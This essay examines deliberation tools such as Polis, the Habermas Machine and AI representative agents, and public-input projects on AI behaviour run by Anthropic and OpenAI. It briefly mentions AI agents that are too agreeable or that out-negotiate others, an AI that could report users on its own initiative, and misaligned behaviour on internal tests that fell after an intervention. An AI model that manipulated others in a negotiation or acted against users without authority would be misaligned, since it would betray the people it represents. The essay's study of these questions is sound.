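In 2015, Taiwan gave Polis its first large test in national policy, on how to regulate Uber. The company had arrived two years earlier, many of its drivers had no professional licence, and taxi drivers thought the competition unfair. After mass protests in 2014 over secretive government, a network of civic-minded programmers called g0v had set up vTaiwan, a process for working out regulations in public. Its organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers to a Polis conversation, and recruited others through Facebook advertisements.

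Close to 2,000 people took part. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, which left 98. The 1,238 people who cast enough votes to be counted fell into two groups, one for Uber and one against. The map's two axes captured about 28% of the variation in their votes, so people who appeared close together could still disagree about a lot.

Both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance and saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve taxis. Agreement depended heavily on wording. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they accepted that the taxi service could be better. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed this.

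These points set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting that August, described in Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and a taxi drivers' association said it was willing to work with Uber's taxi service on agreed terms. In May 2016 the government accepted the consensus points. From July, taxis no longer had to be yellow, and high-end operators could take bookings by app if they did not undercut existing fares.

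The dispute went on anyway. *Regulation of ride-hailing apps in selected places* (2020), a paper by the research office of Hong Kong's Legislative Council, records that Uber left Taiwan in February 2017 after fines of more than US$7 million. It returned two months later, working through car rental companies. In June 2019, under pressure from taxi drivers, the transport ministry ordered rental cars to charge by the hour or the day and to return to the rental office between customers. That October Uber gave in and said it would work with "multipurpose" taxis, which run on a meter, take bookings by app and can be any colour.

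In a transcript on archive.tw, Audrey Tang, who helped run the 2015 consultation, credits it with the "e-taxi" category, which seems to be this one. If so, the consultation did shape the law that Uber eventually came under. But the category attracted few drivers on its own. AmCham Taiwan's *Uber on the Brink Again in Taiwan* (2019) reported that it had just over 1,000 members, compared with Uber's 10,000 drivers, and that the ruling party wanted the taxi industry's support before the 2020 election. Uber moved into the category only after four years, heavy fines and lobbying by one side.

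### Whether Polis is deliberation or a better poll

The instructions on vTaiwan's page for the Uber conversation, *UberX 自用車載客*, told people to begin with "I feel" and that they need not respond to anyone else's view. Polis's makers left out replies to stop individuals from dragging the discussion off topic. Enríquez and colleagues classify Polis as a deliberation platform and blame reply buttons on other platforms for personal attacks. On this view, people deliberate by reading strangers' statements, seeing on the map where others stand, and writing new statements that more people can accept.

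The argument against Polis is that participants hardly ever hear reasons. A 140-character statement has little room for one, and people who disagree with it can't explain why. Gelauff found that the typical first session lasted about four minutes and that only 8.5% of participants were recorded as returning, though the true figure may be higher because people who cleared their cookies would count as new. Few people can therefore have seen how others responded to their statements and tried again. Polis also doesn't brief participants or provide experts for them to hear from. Small and colleagues hoped that showing people their common ground would help break deadlocks, but wrote in 2021 that no study had yet measured how the display affects behaviour.

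If deliberation requires an exchange of reasons, Polis on its own is closer to a better kind of poll than deliberation. Its main advantage over an ordinary poll is that participants write many of the questions. It also spreads influence fairly evenly among them, since everyone gets one vote per statement, however confidently they speak. Whoever seeds and moderates the conversation has much more influence. In the Uber case, the deliberation took place at the meeting afterwards. vTaiwan still uses Polis to gather opinions before a discussion, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*. In 2022, Austria ran five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 people alongside its climate assembly.

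### The Habermas Machine

Polis does not read the statements it sorts. Language models can, and in 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published a system that uses them to write a group's common position. They named it the Habermas Machine. It works with a small group on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and Tessler and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Each person writes a short paragraph with an opinion and the reasons for it.
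2. One language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32, that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The participants also rank several of the leading drafts themselves.
5. Each person writes a critique of the winning statement, and the models use these to draft and rank revised versions.
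6. The participants rank the revisions, then choose between the best one and the original winner.

A round on one question took about 15 minutes. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), and compared the machine's statements with those written by human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the researchers replicated the findings with a demographically representative sample. They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most.

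A preference of 56% is a modest lead, since 50% would be a tie. The difference in speed is more impressive, as the machine took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes. But the mediators were only writing statements, and the Habermas Machine doesn't do the rest of a moderator's work at a citizens' assembly. Its participants also write only to the machine, not to one another.

Later work has mostly disputed the aim and the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's (2025) objection that a system built to maximise agreement may work against people's freedom to reason for themselves, and that Habermas never thought deliberation should be structured to produce consensus. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) warns that AI summaries tend to smooth over disagreements and drop uncommon views, in ways that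 neither participants nor organisers can easily detect. The Habermas Machine partly protects against this by letting people see and criticise its statement. The original experiments found that it weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers at first, then gave the minority extra weight after processing the critiques. No one had decided that it should do this, though critics of majority rule may approve.

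Grossi objects that nobody can in practice retrace how a large language model arrived at a particular sentence, so nobody can fully justify that sentence to the people it is meant to represent. He would use simpler algorithms for important decisions even if they worked somewhat less well. Tessler and colleagues reply that their system's central voting rule is open to inspection, and that organisers could change it, for instance to give minorities more influence. This answers only part of the objection, because the votes it counts are a model's predictions of what people would want.

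People also have to be willing to use such a system. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. This would be a more serious problem in a debate about AI than in one about parking, because AI facilitation would drive away many of the people on one side, which could decide the result.

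### Getting losers to accept a decision

Even a skilful mediator will leave some people on the losing side. Fulay and colleagues tested whether AI could help the losing side accept the result. An AI interviewed each person for about 45 minutes about their life and their views on work, including the minimum wage, race and gender in hiring, and preference for domestic workers. A language model then predicted how far each person would support specific proposals. An interactive chart showed everyone's predicted position, and users could click on a figure to hear that person describe relevant experiences in their own voice.

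The experiment randomly assigned 181 people to do the interview, explore the chart, do both, or do neither. All of them faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the chart rated the decisions as more legitimate, trusted the process more, and thought better of people who disagreed with them. They did not become consistently more curious about those people or more willing to talk to them, partly because the chart sometimes made the divisions more obvious.

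This supports Lynn Sanders's case for testimony, since people responded to strangers' stories. But the participants were paid online workers who lost nothing when a decision went against them. An interface that makes people feel better about losing could have the same effect when the decision is unfair, and a company that wanted public approval for its rules would have a strong reason to use one.

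### AI agents that speak for people

The mediators still need people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that this limits how much anyone can take part in, and proposes giving each person an AI representative. Anthis and colleagues have since tested the idea on AI policy. In their main experiment, 746 Americans divided budgets among four priorities on topics such as AI and privacy. Each person tried three procedures in random order:

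- Single AI: one model interviewed the person, looked at four mock interviews with simulated people, and wrote the budget alone.
- Agents: an AI agent interviewed the person, then argued for them in a discussion with other agents.
- Direct discussion: the person joined the discussion in place of an agent.

In this experiment, "direct discussion" meant that one person talked with four AI agents and another AI wrote up the result. No participant deliberated with another person.

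People preferred to take part themselves. When they compared the three options on a ten-point scale, direct discussion averaged 7.6, agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion on a standard satisfaction questionnaire, and 82% on a fairness questionnaire. The satisfaction figure is lower on other measures, at about 58% in the head-to-head comparison and about 40% in ratings that people gave during the process. Participants split evenly on how agents would compare with a discussion among humans, but they were only imagining that discussion.

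Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt their agent had been "steamrolled". Agents can be too agreeable. In an earlier trial with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues had agents write policies in ordinary prose, and all 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity because everyone already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another.

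In the simulated budget discussions, the researchers scored each agent by how close the final budget came to the one its person wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80. Agents told to write more or cooperate less gained influence, and agents that spoke later or asked for specific numbers also scored higher. Anthropic's Claude gained more influence than its four rivals. If people could choose their own agents, those who could afford a better model or knew how to instruct it might get more of what they wanted. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

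Enríquez and colleagues would not use AI representatives at all. They want AI to help people find information and put their views into words, because they think people have to take part in deliberation themselves to gain the sympathy and changes of mind it can bring. In the experiment, people revised their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after their agents had argued, compared with 15.4 after direct discussion. But the revisions that followed the agents' debate came too late to affect the result.

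Anthis and colleagues think agents are most useful where people cannot take part directly, such as in discussions of confidential information that a company won't release. An agent could read a lab's internal safety reports and argue on behalf of the person it represents without revealing them. That person would have to trust an agent they could not question about its evidence, possibly one built by the same lab. Gutmann and Thompson require that people be able to challenge secret evidence later, which would be hard unless someone outside the company could also read the reports.

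## Public input into how AI models behave

Public opinions on AI, however well collected, have no effect until someone uses them to write a rule or build a model. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit founded by Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, began running what it calls alignment assemblies, which gather public input on how companies should develop AI and how AI should behave. According to its *Alignment Assemblies*, the project runs them because choices such as when to release a model, or how much risk is acceptable, fall by default to a small fraction of the people they are likely to affect.

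Its partners have included Anthropic, OpenAI and the governments of Taiwan and the United Kingdom. According to Democracy Technologies, it took no money from the two companies and kept editorial control over the consultations. This gave it some independence in choosing what to ask, but it had no say in how the companies used the answers.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

The project with Anthropic went further than most consultations because it ended with a trained model. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a written statement of principles that its own staff had chosen. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) tested what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles instead. Five of the seven researchers worked at Anthropic.

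In 2023 a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with family or friends, because pilot runs without this filter produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much. But a Pew survey that March found that only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

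The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants used a version of Polis that made them vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

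Polis divided the voters into two groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement. They went down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's constitution contained 95 and a document of similar length was less likely to cause trouble in training. The cut-off fell at a score of 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% agreement in each group, or with 95% in one and 77% in the other. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off, so more of the public's statements would have been included if Anthropic's constitution had been longer.

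Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Several people did this independently and then resolved their differences. Some of their decisions still had consequences that the voters never saw.

Moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. An AI agent that can send email could report a user's crime, so whether it should is now a practical question, and nobody knows how the participants would have voted on it. The researchers also removed repeated ideas, so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had thought of it. But Anthropic's own constitution used the word "harmless" six times, which let the company's staff emphasise what mattered most to them in a way the public could not.

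The scoring had a bigger effect because it filtered out anything the two groups disagreed about. If they had split over questions about dangerous drug doses, no rule on the subject would have passed. The model would have had only general principles about being helpful and avoiding harm, which conflict in this case. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

Huang and colleagues were encouraged by how little the participants disagreed. Their polarization index is 1 minus the gap between the share who agree with a statement and the share who disagree, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median was 0.25, which corresponds to a vote of about 87% to 13% if nobody passes. They suggest that public participation in AI might transcend partisan divides. Perhaps it could, but some of the agreement may reflect uncontroversial statements, since almost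 any group would agree that AI should be respectful.

### What the public's principles changed

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model writes pairs of responses to a prompt and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle from the constitution. These choices are then used as training data. The researchers trained a "Public" model on the new constitution and a "Standard" model on Anthropic's, with the same data, settings and random seeds, so any difference in behaviour should come from the constitutions.

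The clearest difference was in social bias. The test uses questions that the model can't answer from the information given, to see whether it relies on a stereotype. The Public model was less biased on all nine dimensions, which included age, race and religion. The improvement was relatively large for disability. The public had asked for responses that are accessible to disabled people, and Anthropic's constitution did not specifically mention this.

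The new principles did not make the model less capable. It scored 72.3% on a test of language understanding and 85.6% on school mathematics, against 72.4% and 85.2% for the Standard model. Human raters found the two about equally helpful and the Standard model slightly more harmless. The difference in harmlessness was 22 Elo points, which means raters would prefer the Standard model's answer about 53% of the time.

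About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. But the Public model declined more often to give an opinion on political questions. As a result, its answers to opinion surveys were two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans in every political group. This is not necessarily a failure, since people may not want a chatbot to share their politics.

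None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its principles. When the researchers asked it about some principles, its answers tended to agree with those in its own constitution, but a model can express agreement with a rule and still break it. The result therefore shows that public input can change a model without damaging it, but not how faithfully the change reflects what people asked for.

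The Public model remained an experiment, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

### OpenAI's ten experiments

In May 2023, OpenAI announced a grant programme to pay outside teams to develop methods for gathering public input into how AI models behave. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, and ten received $100,000 each. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what the ten teams learned.

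One team developed generative social choice, in which a language model writes the kind of short, proportional list that Grossi describes. Suppose 100 people have described in their own words how far a chatbot should adapt to each user, and the list has room for five statements. The model searches for a statement that a group of 20 would support as strongly as possible. The program sets them aside, searches again among the other 80, and continues until everyone has a statement. If the model predicts people's reactions accurately, 20 people who strongly share a view can't all end up with statements they only weakly support. The list gives a company a fair picture of the disagreement, but the company must still choose which of the five positions its chatbot will follow by default.

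The Collective Dialogues team wanted a single policy. Participants answered open questions and voted on one another's answers, and the team used software to find answers with support across different groups. AI turned these into policy clauses, experts edited them, and the public voted on the result. Every guideline the team produced with American participants, including one on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. But a few people in each session thought it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and they strongly disliked the majority's choices. A clause calling for regular updates to the policy won 85% support on average, so the participants seem to have agreed with Gutmann and Thompson that decisions should stay open to revision.

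Many teams found that public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next, which makes a single consultation a poor basis for a rule that lasts for years. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and most struggled to reach people with poor internet access. A team in the Philippines found that speech recognition software transcribed major local languages such as Tagalog poorly. OpenAI responded by setting up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

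### A thousand people rank a chatbot's answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the team's main study, which recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English. Each person looked at 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave, and they worked alone, without hearing anyone else's reasons.

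OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, as OpenAI's remarks about "pairwise preferences" suggest, random rankings would match 50% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had learned from human preferences in earlier training, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Model Spec. Ranking the answers again without the Model Spec would have shown how much.

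Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The team used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed changes and tested whether the changes brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read people's explanations and drafted the changes. The researcher was slower but noticed things the model missed. For example, people would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent.

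OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one they adopted. The Model Spec already allowed general political persuasion. The new wording clarified that this covers any political subject, including a particular politician or party, as long as the content is for a broad audience and does not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group.

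OpenAI turned down two other proposals. Many participants wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI thought the risk of targeting individuals on a mass scale was too great. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its own intentions, but that it needed more research and better safeguards first.

OpenAI had good reasons to hesitate. Someone who ranks one answer to one prompt has no reason to think about millions of voters each receiving a different message, or about children who pretend to be adults. But OpenAI could have put these arguments to the participants and then asked them again, as a deliberative poll does. It also did not show them the final proposals.

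OpenAI's Model Spec contains defaults, many of which users can override for themselves, and hard rules, which they can't. OpenAI says the more authority a rule has, the less likely public input is to change it. There is a case for this, because many of the hard rules guard against catastrophic harm. But it also means the public has the least influence over the rules that nobody can opt out of.

### What the companies did next

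Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five named people and "several Claude models" among its contributors. Anthropic says it also sought feedback from outside experts. Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, including two Catholic clergy. Anthropic did not ask a representative sample of the public to help draft the constitution.

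The new format also makes the 2023 method harder to reuse. The old constitution was a list of separate principles, so researchers could swap in sentences that the public had written. The new one is a long document that explains why Anthropic wants Claude to have certain values, and nobody could assemble such an explanation from the most popular one-line statements. An assembly could still criticise a draft or settle particular disputes, such as the one about drug doses.

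Anthropic has also asked far more people for their opinions. According to Landemore, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped it would do, all within a week in 2025. Anthropic (2026) then published the first Public Record survey, for which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in late 2025, including people who don't use AI. Of the respondents, 64% worried about job losses and 71% wanted the government to have a role in developing and regulating AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

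Neither study gave anyone a vote on Claude's rules. In the survey, people who used AI every day, both at work and at home, trusted AI companies more than other Americans did and were less likely to want development slowed. A consultation that reaches people through a chatbot, as Landemore's proposed global consultation would at first, will overrepresent these users and their views.

More recently, Anthropic has turned to religious and philosophical traditions. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes its talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one session, scholars discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a reminder of its ethical commitments, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. This is a rare case in which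 talking to outsiders quickly led to a technical experiment. But Anthropic chose the participants for their knowledge, so they were advisers rather than representatives of the public.

Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from different departments approves the final version, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Public feedback is one of several things that prompt changes.

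Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its grant programme, tells Anthropic that the will to use public deliberation is missing, and that the gap "isn't proof of concept". She thinks OpenAI's programme fell far short of what the company's reach could support. The Odyssean Institute also complains of very little follow-through. Both are right about that, but the proof of concept is less complete than Landemore suggests. The 2023 experiment showed that a company can train a good model on principles most people share, but it did not test whether the public can settle the questions that divide it, which are the ones a company most needs help with.

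### Whether the public should be asked at all

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that more public participation in decisions about AI would be a mistake. He makes five objections:

- Many decisions about AI don't need democratic legitimacy in the first place, because they don't involve the kind of power that a state has over its citizens.
- Participation duplicates the work of legislatures, regulators and courts.
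- It takes time and money, which can itself create injustice.
- It is morally short-sighted, because people concentrate on the matter in front of them and overlook others.
- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it.

He would rather make the public bodies that already govern technology more democratic.

OpenAI's grant teams had trouble reaching people with poor access to digital technology, and participants in its 2025 study judged erotica without weighing the risks to children. Both problems depend partly on the method. Snohomish County paid its assembly members and provided childcare, and its experts could raise points that the members would have missed.

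The objection about legitimacy depends on whether people can avoid AI. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's rules can use another chatbot, but a patient can't easily avoid the system their hospital uses. Abiri (2024) argues in *Public Constitutional AI* that AI decisions are becoming inescapable in health care, education and law, and that the public must therefore help design and constrain the systems that make them. Himmelreich's argument is stronger for a chatbot's tone than for a model that helps decide who gets treatment.

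*Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Nicolas McMullan and Frazier, 2026) points out that the First Amendment's protection of free speech is an obstacle to American regulation of what AI constitutions contain. An American government may therefore be unable to write Claude's values into law, even if voters want it to. A company that invites a citizens' assembly to write those values doesn't face this obstacle.

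Other critics worry more about what companies gain from public participation than about participation itself. In *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help*, Stilgoe writes that some companies know they have a democracy problem, and notes that participants in the Anthropic project voted on statements such as "AI should be interesting". A company could claim that agreement on such statements shows public approval of everything else it does. The word "constitution" adds to this danger. The Institute for Law & AI observes that AI constitutions, unlike legal ones, do not signal the consent of the governed, and that no outside body settles disputes about what AI constitutions mean.

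Huang and colleagues declined to present their results as the will of the American public, and warned that work like theirs could distract from public input into how companies are run. They did not ask participants whether Anthropic should build a more powerful model, or how fast. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that research on AI and democracy relies too much on lotteries and deliberation, and should pay more attention to lasting democratic publics. A trade union or a patients' association, unlike a panel that disbands after a week, can check a year later whether the company kept its word.

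### Who keeps the final say

AI companies have reasons beyond self-interest for keeping control. They know things about their models that they can't safely publish, and they have to act quickly when a model misbehaves. They may also be liable for the harm their products do, and it would be odd to make a company pay for harm caused by a rule it couldn't refuse. Nearly half of the Americans in the Public Record survey put legal liability among the best ways to ensure that AI serves humanity. Many disagreements also don't need a collective decision, because the company can let each user adjust the chatbot.

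These are reasons to keep a veto in some cases, but not to keep every decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell the difference with "democracy levels", which grade an organisation by how much decision-making power it has handed to a democratic process, from deciding everything alone, through taking advice, to being bound by the result. The paper describes Anthropic's experiment and Meta's forums as promising first steps. It answers Himmelreich in part by arguing that democratic control is particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole, an argument that does not require a company to convene an assembly to choose its chatbot's default tone.

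The framework also helps people recognize unearned claims to legitimacy, because it draws attention away from the number of participants. OpenAI's study and Anthropic's 81,000 interviews would both rank low, since each company remained free to ignore what it heard. Anthropic's 2023 experiment is harder to place because the public's statements determined most of the Public model's constitution, but no customer ever used that model.

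A company could give public input more weight without giving up its veto. Before a consultation began, it could promise to adopt any proposal that passed a stated threshold unless its safety staff objected, and to publish any objection by a fixed date. The Snohomish County council at least agreed in advance to respond to its assembly. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made a comparable public promise about its consultations.
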